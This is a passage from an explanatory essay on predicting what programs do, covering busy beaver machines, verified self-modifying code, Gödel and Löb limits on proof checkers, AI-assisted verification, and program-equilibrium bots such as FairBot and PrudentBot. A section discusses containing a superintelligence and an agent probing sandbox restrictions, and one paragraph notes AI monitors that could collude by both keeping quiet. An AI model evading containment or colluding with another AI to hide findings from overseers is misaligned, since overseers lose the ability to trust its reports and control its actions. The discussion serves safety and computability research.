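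Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), and admit that they are continuing a tradition of such predictions. Radó called the situation for four states entirely hopeless in 1963, and Brady settled the four-state case twenty years later. The list of undecided six-state machines is still shrinking, and according to the wiki, AI has contributed substantially to work on the final thousand or so.

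The longest-running six-state machine that researchers have shown to halt is also a good example of prediction. It takes more steps than a tower of powers of ten whose height is a second such tower. The height of that second tower is a third, made of about eight tens. No computer could ever carry out this run, but researchers know that it ends because their simulators prove general rules about what the machine does over long stretches, then apply those rules instead of simulating every step.

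Nobody designed these machines to weigh options or to refer to themselves. Other small machines are hard to predict for a reason visible in their code. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that goes through the even numbers and halts if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. A 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, which accepted it. Mathematicians now know that the 744-state machine never halts because they know more mathematics,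 while the machine itself has not changed.

### Programs that rewrite or compile themselves

Engineers have verified, from outside, several programs that change or process their own code, so self-reference does not make a program impossible to analyse.

Suppose the first line of the boiler code switches the boiler on when the room is below 18 degrees. We add a second line that overwrites the 18 with 20 at six every evening, and a third that changes it back at ten. Although the program's text now changes, an engineer can treat it as data and prove that the number in the first line is always 18 or 20. The number starts at 18, and only the two new lines change it, to 20 or back to 18. So the program never switches the boiler on when the room is at 20 degrees or above.

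*Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) develops a general method along these lines for machine code, with proofs in Coq. Earlier methods assumed that a program's instructions stay the same while it runs. The new method drops that assumption and treats instructions in memory like any other stored values.

Real processors add a complication because they keep copies of recently used instructions in a cache, and they may still run the old copy of an instruction after a program has overwritten it. Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* includes this cache in a mathematical model of x86, a common family of processors. A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running, so it constantly writes instructions that the processor then runs. Myreen proved two such compilers correct, one that produces all the code at once and one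 that produces it piece by piece, on demand.

The CakeML compiler is written in the language it compiles, so it can compile its own source code. Its developers proved, in the proof assistant HOL4, that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. The theorem covers every source program the compiler accepts, including the compiler's own source, so that case needs no new kind of reasoning. The developers carried out this self-compilation inside HOL4 and obtained a machine-code compiler that the theorem also covers.

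All these proofs succeed because the program's access to its code follows rules that the observer can read. Any program, even a payroll system, would be much harder to verify if it accepted replacement instructions from strangers over the internet. That difficulty would come from the strangers' instructions rather than from self-reference.

### What a proof checker cannot prove about itself

Proof checkers are programs that can check proofs about programs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It runs between 20% and 50% slower than the original checker and can check all of mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Because Lean can also express theorems about programs written in it, one can state and prove facts about this checker in the language it checks. Carneiro reports initial steps towards doing so.

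Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, limits what such a project can achieve. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that let a program check whether any text is a valid proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

A program similar to Contrary gives a short proof. Let F be such a system. Let Searcher be a program that obtains its own text and then goes through all possible texts, shortest first, looking for a valid proof in F that Searcher never stops. If it finds one, it stops.

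Suppose that there were such a proof in F. Searcher would find it and stop after some finite number of steps. F could then also prove that Searcher stops, simply by listing those steps, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, there is no such proof, and Searcher runs forever. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out within F itself. F therefore proves the statement "if F is consistent, Searcher never stops". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it would follow within F that Searcher never stops, and a consistent F has no proof of that. (Löb's theorem, which matters when programs reason about one another, is a close relative of this result.)

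For Lean, this means that someone might well prove within Lean that a checker applies Lean's rules without error, but nobody can prove within Lean that those rules never lead to a contradiction, unless they do lead to one. A stronger system, such as set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets, may prove that Lean's rules are consistent. But that system cannot prove its own consistency either, so confidence in it has to come from elsewhere, such as long experience with the axioms or an understanding of what they describe.

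Researchers have built machines of this sort. Blanchard and colleagues mention one with 748 states that halts if and only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, contains a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but the theory cannot prove that it does. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, reports a 372-state machine that never halts, although Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, cannot settle whether it halts. Anyone who accepts somewhat stronger axioms can prove that it never does.

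Here self-reference does have an effect: an observer who reasons only in the program's own system cannot prove certain truths about the program. An outside observer can add the premise that the system is consistent, and then she knows what Searcher does and why. Her knowledge depends on that premise, but a proof about a payroll program also depends on the consistency of the system it is written in.

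In practice, proof checkers have failed for more ordinary reasons. In July 2026 the verification expert Ramana Kumar published an apparent formal refutation of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. ITHome's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that Kumar then noticed that the same method made the proof checker Lean accept a plain falsehood. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the problem to a short example. Lean's rules were sound, but the example showed that its kernel, the small core that checks proofs, sometimes skipped a check the rules required on a certain type of definition. Lean's developers released a repair the day he reported it.

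One protection against such errors is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. The Hindustan Times article points out that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. This answers much of the worry that having one program check another is circular, but it doesn't help if the rules the kernels share are inconsistent.

A proof also covers only the program it is about. Gopinathan's blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The error was in the Lean runtime, the unverified software that the program needs to run.

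### Verification in 2026

Until recently, the effort such proofs required was a greater obstacle than any theorem. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read the proofs line by line.

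The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about all inputs up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the result is limited to 239 entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors.

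Rice's theorem rules out a single method for proving such behaviour for every program. The project didn't need one, since it targeted a list of particular programs that people had written to work properly. When a program lacked the property, trying to prove it could reveal why. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes an error in an image decoder that years of testing had missed and that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed errors like this and then wrote proofs for the corrected programs.

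### Can anyone decide whether an AI program is harmful?

The most prominent use of undecidability in discussions of AI is in arguments about safety. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no one can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The paper assumes that such an agent would contain a program that can run any other program, on inputs that may be as complex as the state of the world. It argues that strict containment would require simulating this program, and that doing so is infeasible both in theory and in practice.

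The core of the argument is a reduction from the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P in isolation, with access only to P's own memory, so that P itself can't harm anyone. If P stops, the second program then does something harmful. The second program therefore causes harm exactly when P stops. A checker that could always decide whether running a given program would harm people could thus solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

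Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reach a similar result. They use Rice's theorem to show that, for any non-trivial requirement on how a model's outputs relate to its inputs, it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies it. But they draw a different practical conclusion. They recommend building the guarantee into a system's architecture instead of trying to establish it for an arbitrary finished model. Developers can start from a finite set of operations that provably satisfy the requirement and construct an endless list of systems that provably satisfy it too. Melo and colleagues would also require the system to always reach a final state after finitely many steps.

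Suppose, for example, that a city wants to be certain that no route planner ever sends a driver down a closed road. No checker can decide this for every possible planner. But the city can put any planner inside a short outer program, which runs the planner for at most ten seconds, compares the suggested route with a list of closed roads, and returns the route only if it contains none of them. Otherwise it returns "stay where you are". The combination never sends anyone down a road on the list, whatever the inner planner does, even if that planner is Contrary or an interpreter running a stranger's code. The time limit serves as the halting requirement, since without it the driver might wait forever.

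This answers the logical part of the argument from undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that no checker classifies every program correctly, but safety doesn't require one that does. A checker may also answer "don't know", and a cautious authority can reject every program that gets this answer. The theorem implies that such an authority must reject some harmless programs. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of them are useful, and computability theory doesn't provide an estimate. A guarantee doesn't always require simulation either, since the proof about A* covers infinitely many maps without simulating the program on any of them.

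The assumption that a superintelligence could carry out any program is more troubling, because then no method settles every input for the agent, just as none does for the interpreter. But a phone that runs any app its owner installs is in the same position. Its designers restrict what apps can do, for example by denying them access to one another's files, and don't need to predict what each app will compute. How well such restrictions would hold against an agent looking for flaws in them is a serious question, but the answer depends on engineering and the agent's abilities, and little on the halting problem.

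The constructive reply is harder to apply to harmful actions than to closed roads. The outer program works for closed roads because the city has a complete list of them, and comparing a route with a list is easy. There is no comparable list of harmful actions, and whether an action harms somebody often depends on facts that appear nowhere in the program or its input. Melo and colleagues treat defining human values as a separate problem, which their construction doesn't solve.

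A system can also be unsafe even if each of its operations is safe. Suppose a medical program has one operation, "give 10 milligrams", and a single dose is harmless. Twenty doses in an hour may kill the patient. Developers therefore have to show that the system stays safe under every permitted combination of operations. For this program, they would need a limit on the total dose, which the program could enforce by keeping a running sum.

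The argument from undecidability also applies to ordinary software. If the second program printed a wrong payslip instead of causing harm, the same reasoning would show that no checker can decide, for every payroll program, whether it ever prints a wrong payslip. Companies still verify and repair payroll software, because they need answers only about the programs they use.

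## Can an outsider work out what programs will do when they reason about each other?

Minimax avoids circularity because it predicts its opponent with a fixed rule. Two programs that read each other's code seem to have no such starting point. Game theorists and logicians have studied this situation since the 1980s, mostly in a game small enough to check by hand.

### A single game between readable programs

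In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that in a single round both will defect and get 1, although both would rather have 3.

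Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the text of the other and returns "cooperate" or "defect". They play only once, so neither has a reputation to protect. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of DefectBot, a program that always defects, form such an equilibrium. In the interesting cases, both programs cooperate.

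An obvious design is a program that runs its opponent's code on its own text and copies the result. This program, Mirror, cooperates with CooperateBot (which always cooperates) and defects against DefectBot. But if two Mirrors meet, the first starts a copy of the second, which starts a copy of the first, and so on, and neither ever returns an action. An observer can see this from the code without running it.

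The oldest remedy is for programs to compare their texts. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, and a player who replaces one of them with any other program gets at most 1 point, so the pair is an equilibrium. This cooperation is very fragile. If somebody adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't alter the program's instructions.

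A second remedy keeps the simulation but gives it a chance to stop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes this design, called ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε the program cooperates at once, and otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its action. Suppose ε is 1/10 and two such programs meet. Each program in the chain of simulations has a 1 in 10 chance of ending it, so the chain contains ten programs on average and exceeds a hundred only about once in 38,000 games. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players get 3 points. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 4 points a tenth of the time and 1 point otherwise, or 1.3 on average. Switching to DefectBot is better only when ε exceeds 2/3, because DefectBot then averages more than 3.

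### Why two FairBots cooperate

The third remedy replaces simulation with proof. FairBot searches for a proof, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements about programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is much harder to work out from their code. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Since each proof seems to depend on the other, one might expect both searches to fail, and mutual defection and mutual cooperation both seem to fit the code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) present a proof, first found by Vladimir Slepnev, that the two programs cooperate.

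The proof relies on Löb's theorem (1955), by which a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that sentence for every P, which may be surprising, since one would expect a good system to do so. For example, if P is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

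The general case follows from Gödel's theorem too. Suppose a system F proves "if P is provable in F, then P". Let F* be F plus the axiom "P is false". F* proves that F does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true, contrary to the axiom. But if F does not prove P, then F* is consistent, since any contradiction from "P is false" would give a proof of P in F. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out in F*, so F* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, F* is therefore inconsistent. So "P is false" leads to a contradiction in F, and F proves P.

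Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. According to the code, A is true exactly if B is provable, and B is true exactly if A is provable. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable, because each follows from "A and B" in one line.
2. Since B is provable, A is true. Since A is provable, B is true. So "A and B" is true.
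3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code and simple facts about proofs, all of which are available within the system. The system therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument never assumes that the two texts are the same, so it also works for FairBots in different programming languages. Mutual defection would fit the code only if no proof existed, and one does. The regress that traps two Mirrors doesn't arise, because a proof about a search need not repeat the search. (Löb's theorem also plays a part in the five-and-ten problem, about a program that reasons about its own choice.)

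### Computing the outcome level by level

A FairBot with unlimited time would search forever against DefectBot, since there is no proof to find. Barasz and colleagues therefore work with idealised programs, whose actions depend on whether a proof exists, not on how long the search takes. For a large class of these programs, an outsider can work out what they will do by filling in a table, without having to discover an argument like the one above.

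The table has levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "P is provable" counts as true if P holds at every lower level. There is nothing below level 0, so everything counts as provable there. She works out each program's action at level 0, then at level 1, and so on until the actions stop changing. Those final actions are the ones the programs really take.

Level 0 describes what the programs would do if the formal system were inconsistent and proved everything. The next few levels correspond to subtler defects, such as being consistent but proving its own inconsistency. If the real system has none of these defects, only the settled values matter. A level never counts as lower than itself, because in this logic one can't in general infer P from "P is provable". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* gives the same reason.

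At level 0 every statement counts as provable, even a false one, so FairBot cooperates with any opponent. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates at level 1 because the other cooperated at level 0, and both keep cooperating at every later level. Against DefectBot, FairBot defects from level 1 on, because DefectBot defected at level 0.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 points, when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and a stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The stronger system is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That axiom is false at level 0, so the second condition depends only on levels from 1 upwards.

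When PrudentBot meets FairBot, the second condition holds at every level, because FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on. The first condition then works as it does between two FairBots, and both programs cooperate throughout. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both conditions, the second condition would also count FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot at level 0, so PrudentBot would defect at level 1. FairBot would then defect at level 2, and both would defect from then on.

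| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Settled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | both cooperate |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | both defect |
| PrudentBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | only CooperateBot cooperates |

The method covers what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action is determined by finitely many claims about what is provable, combined using "and", "or" and "not". These claims may concern only what the opponent does against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. "Simpler" means having a lower rank, and ranks are whole numbers starting at 0, so the chain of references to other agents always ends.

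The table always settles as well. As the levels rise, a claim that something is provable can change only from true to false, because once a statement fails at one level, every later level has that failure below it. There are finitely many claims, so only finitely many changes are possible. The observer can stop when no claim changes from one level to the next, because then the actions don't change either, and every later level will be the same.

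She has to compare the claims as well as the actions, though. PrudentBot and CooperateBot both cooperate at levels 0 and 1, and PrudentBot doesn't defect until level 2. But the claim that Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction, which is implicit in PrudentBot's second condition, changed truth value between levels 0 and 1. Mennen (2017), in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, states the slightly more general result that a modal agent's behaviour is eventually constant no matter what the other player does at each level.

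Even programs built to be contrary can reach stable behavior. OppositeBot defects if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Two OppositeBots defect at level 0. At level 1, the claim that there is a proof of cooperation counts as false because both defected at level 0, so both cooperate, and they do so at every later level for the same reason. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they cooperate, because such a proof would make them defect. An outsider who trusts that Peano arithmetic is consistent still knows that they cooperate, just as she knew that Searcher never stops.

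This is consistent with the undecidability of questions about programs in general. Provability logic, the logic behind the table, is decidable, but Arbital's *Modal combat* notes the tradeoff that it lacks quantifiers such as "for every program". The method therefore can't handle a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that no program can exploit. It also can't handle CliqueBot, whose action depends on how the opponent's text is written, because modal agents always treat two opponents alike if the system can prove that they behave alike.

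### Searches with a limit

Limiting the length of the proofs ensures that the program always stops. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is 10, the program finds nothing and defects. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough.

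Nobody has worked out how large *k* must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests computing the smallest sufficient *k* for a pair of very simple programs. He also reports that in July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected one of the theorem's assumptions.

Checking all texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the program as Critch describes it is impractical. But the theorem does not depend on the order. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) remark in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that if the search begins with the right proof, both programs finish in a fraction of a second.

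The limit causes trouble when one program has to prove that another program's search fails. One example is a program that searches for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If the program's proof system proves only truths, the search must fail, because success would make the proven statement false. So the program defects. An outsider can prove this in a few lines, but that system has no proof of it that fits within *k* characters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that certifying the failure of a search can take more resources than the search itself.

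A PrudentBot with a limit faces the same difficulty, since it must prove that its opponent's search for a proof about DefectBot fails. The extra axiom makes this provable in the idealised version, but it doesn't make the proof short. If the necessary proofs fit within the limit, two PrudentBots cooperate, and otherwise they defect. Showing that the proofs fit would settle an open question in logic about how briefly a system can prove that it contains no short contradiction. So no outsider yet knows how this match ends, even though both programs are only a few lines long.

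### Where experts guessed wrong

Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen consider the match between two limited FairBots got the outcome wrong at first. Critch and colleagues later put the question to about 100 graduate students and faculty members, who had five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% expected the search to run out and the program to defect.

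The 2022 paper also examines a program that appears friendlier than FairBot, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, though many readers expect them to be more cooperative than two FairBots. The argument is the one for FairBot with cooperation and defection swapped. Critch and colleagues discuss three tempting but mistaken ways to reach a different answer. One is to look for a reduction to smaller limits, as one might in a repeated game, but these programs play once, with one limit. Another is to conclude that both answers are possible, which can't be right for deterministic programs that always stop. The most popular is to imagine an endless stack of proofs about proofs, a picture that Löb's theorem shows to be wrong.

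The authors themselves made a mistake about a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They leave it as an easy exercise to show that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every program. A proof that the program will defect also proves the statement it looks for, because an "if" sentence is true when its first half is false. Such a proof would therefore make it defect, and Löb's theorem shows that one exists.

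The level-by-level method gives the right answer here in two lines, at least for the version without a limit. At level 0 everything is provable, so the program defects. The statement held at level 0, where the program didn't cooperate, so the program defects again at level 1, and likewise at every higher level. The method is just as quick for the friendly program, which defects against its copy at level 0 and every level after that.

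This strongly suggests that intuition is a poor guide to such programs, but it is weak evidence for a philosophical obstacle, because in each case a short calculation produced an answer that everyone could check. The surprise also doesn't depend on having two agents or a choice. A payroll program might search for a proof that it will print "done", and print "done" if it finds one. People would probably expect this search to fail as well, but by Löb's theorem it succeeds, as long as any limit on the search is high enough.

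A better argument for an obstacle is that the calculation shows what the programs do without explaining why. Critch and colleagues concede that their proof may feel unsatisfying, because its central sentence refers to itself and has no obvious connection with the programs. They conjecture that a more illuminating proof exists. The table partly explains the results. At level 0 each program takes whichever action a proof would trigger, and if two copies trigger each other this way, they continue to do so at every later level. FairBot responds to a proof by cooperating, while the friendly program responds by defecting, and this one difference in the code accounts for the opposite results.

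Knowing every outcome doesn't tell a player which program to submit. Barasz and colleagues point out that no program does best against all opponents, because for any program somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. But this is a problem of choice, which even a player who understood all the programs perfectly would face.

### Machine-checked outcomes and partial knowledge

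Because these arguments are easy to get wrong, researchers have begun to check them by computer. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, presented nine programs in Lean and theorems about the outcome of every pairing. An AI system then proved 40 of the 45 theorems again without help. The November 2026 paper by Duclaux and colleagues has a larger collection. AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. It settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. For the other nine, it proves how the outcome depends on whether certain proofs fit within the limit.

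One new result settles the match between the limited FairBot and the friendly program, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Duclaux and colleagues chose a formal system in which swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must defect and the friendly program must cooperate. This holds for every limit *k*, and an outsider can know it without running any searches.

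The same paper also covers programs that know only part of each other's code. Each program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a high enough total probability. In one series of simulations, programs required a total of 80%. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. These figures assume that the proofs in the unsettled pairings don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no single transparency threshold.

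Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other program learns about it, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so both players defect. Cooperation isn't always welcome, though. They are concerned with AI agents that are supposed to report on one another, where mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet.

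Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace program texts with numbers. In their simplest model, each player picks a number, and its probability of cooperating rises with the sum of its own number and γ times the other player's number, where γ measures how strongly each responds to the other. Suppose both numbers are near 0 and one player raises its own slightly. For every percentage point this adds to its own probability of cooperating, the other player's probability rises by γ percentage points. In this game, a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 3 when the other cooperates, so the change raises its expected score if 3γ is greater than 1. Players who adjust their numbers selfishly therefore start moving towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3, and towards defection if it is below.

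Todorov and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they added a small neural network to the formula. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, players that started with no response didn't reliably end up cooperating. An outsider can analyse these games with ordinary calculus, but it helps a great deal that the researchers wrote down the formula connecting the numbers to the actions.

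### Opponents too opaque for proofs

FairBot is of little use against a program that nobody can prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network and recommends simulation for such cases. The ε-grounded program only needs to run its opponent. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. For ε = 1/10 and *p* = 80%, that is 82%. The formula holds for any opponent that eventually returns an action, so an observer can prove it without knowing how the opponent works. But she has to find *p* another way, for example by running the opponent many times.

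Simulating designs can also cooperate with proving ones, as Oesterheld showed for the ε-grounded program and FairBot. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and then the ε-grounded program does too, whether by chance or by copying. Löb's theorem turns this conditional into a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot. With ε = 1/10, the two cooperate if PrudentBot requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot at least 90% of the time. If PrudentBot requires a higher rate, it defects.

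Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others nine times out of ten, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program's depth is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. At depth 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates the others with the beginning of the list removed, which gives them a smaller depth, so the simulations must end. They proved that without a shared list, simulation can't achieve every equilibrium that programs can reach by comparing texts.

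## What happens when a prediction reaches the program it is about?

FairBot, PrudentBot and the other programs read each other's code in their matches, but none of them received the outside observer's forecast. Suppose she now gives a program her forecast before it acts. A program that makes every forecast it receives false can be written in a single line of code.

### A planner that does the opposite

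Let Defier be a route planner with a message box and one rule: if the message is the single word "motorway", return the river road, and otherwise return the motorway. If an observer types "motorway", the planner returns the river road. If she types "river road", it returns the motorway. The argument that she cannot announce a correct forecast has four premises:

1. She types the name of one of the two roads before the planner chooses.
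2. The planner receives what she typed.
3. It returns the road she did not name.
4. Her forecast is correct only if the planner returns the road she named.

Whichever road she names, the planner returns the other one, so her forecast is false. This is true regardless of what she knows or how fast her computer is, so studying the planner for longer can't help her.

But the argument needs the second premise. If she writes her forecast in a notebook and leaves the message box empty, the planner returns the motorway, and she can predict this by reading the rule. If a colleague types "motorway", the planner returns the river road, and she can write that down correctly too. She can even type "motorway" herself while writing "river road" in the notebook. She then knows what the planner will do and that the forecast she typed is false.

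She can also give the planner a true description of itself by typing the whole rule into the box. That text is not the single word "motorway", so the planner returns the motorway, as the rule prescribes. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a similar device, a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given "red". Ismael adds that a more complex device could recognise predictions in many other forms. Such a device might treat the typed rule as a prediction that it will return the motorway, and return the river road instead, but then the rule would no longer describe it accurately.

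Contrary, the program in the halting proof, has to run an analyser on its own text to get a forecast, but Defier contains no analyser and no description of itself. Its rule would work the same way if the box were labelled "Your favourite road".

The same thing can happen without computers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road to make it wrong. If the map shows the road passing north of a hill, they build it to the south, and vice versa. A surveyor who knows their plans can still draw a correct map, as long as the builders don't see it.

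### Forecasts that stay correct after an announcement

Many programs react to forecasts without making all of them false. Suppose a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma reads a forecast *p* of the probability that it will cooperate, and then cooperates with probability 0.9 − 0.5*p*. If the observer announces 0.8, the probability is 0.5, so she is wrong. If she changes the forecast to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.65, and she is wrong again. But if she announces 0.6, the solution of *p* = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, she is right. A forecast that remains correct after the program has learned of it is called a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, use the same idea for an AI system whose forecasts can influence the events it forecasts.

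Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself, according to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). In *Reflexive Prediction*, a 1965 reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe the worry as an infinite regress in which the forecaster allows for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and so on.

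In the example, each correction halves the error, so the regress approaches 0.6. If the program instead cooperated with probability 1 − *p*, a forecaster who started at 0.2 would correct the forecast to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on forever, even though 0.5 is a correct forecast. A regress that never settles therefore doesn't show that there is no fixed point, because repeated correction can fail to find one that exists.

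Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions, and Herbert Simon proved the same for election forecasts that year. As Palacio-Vera (2023) summarises in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, such a forecast exists if the predicted quantity stays within bounds and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that the quantity never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

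A graph of the program's real probability of cooperating against the announced one shows why this is enough. On the diagonal, the two are equal. The curve cannot lie below the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at a forecast of 1, because every probability is between 0 and 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

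A program that switches at a threshold may have no fixed point, because its probability of cooperating can jump across the diagonal, where forecast and probability are equal. Suppose it cooperates with probability 0.8 if the forecast is below 0.5, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Only 0.8 and 0.2 could be correct forecasts, but announcing 0.8 makes the probability 0.2, and announcing 0.2 makes it 0.8. Not every jump has this effect. If the program cooperated with probability 0.6 at or above the threshold, a forecast of 0.6 would be correct.

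Whether a fixed point exists can also depend on what the forecast is about. Suppose 100 voters split evenly between two candidates, and a 101st always votes against the candidate whom the newspaper names as the winner. The newspaper can't name the winner correctly, but it can announce that each candidate will get about 50% of the vote and be right to within half a percentage point.

To find a fixed point, a forecaster must know how the audience reacts. If the program gave the forecast half as much weight, cooperating with probability 0.9 − 0.25*p*, the correct announcement would be 0.72 instead of 0.6. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters would have to know every equation of the economic model, including how far the public believes them, and so might never discover the correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in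 some otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. An engineer who can read the program's code is better placed than these forecasters, because the code specifies the reaction.

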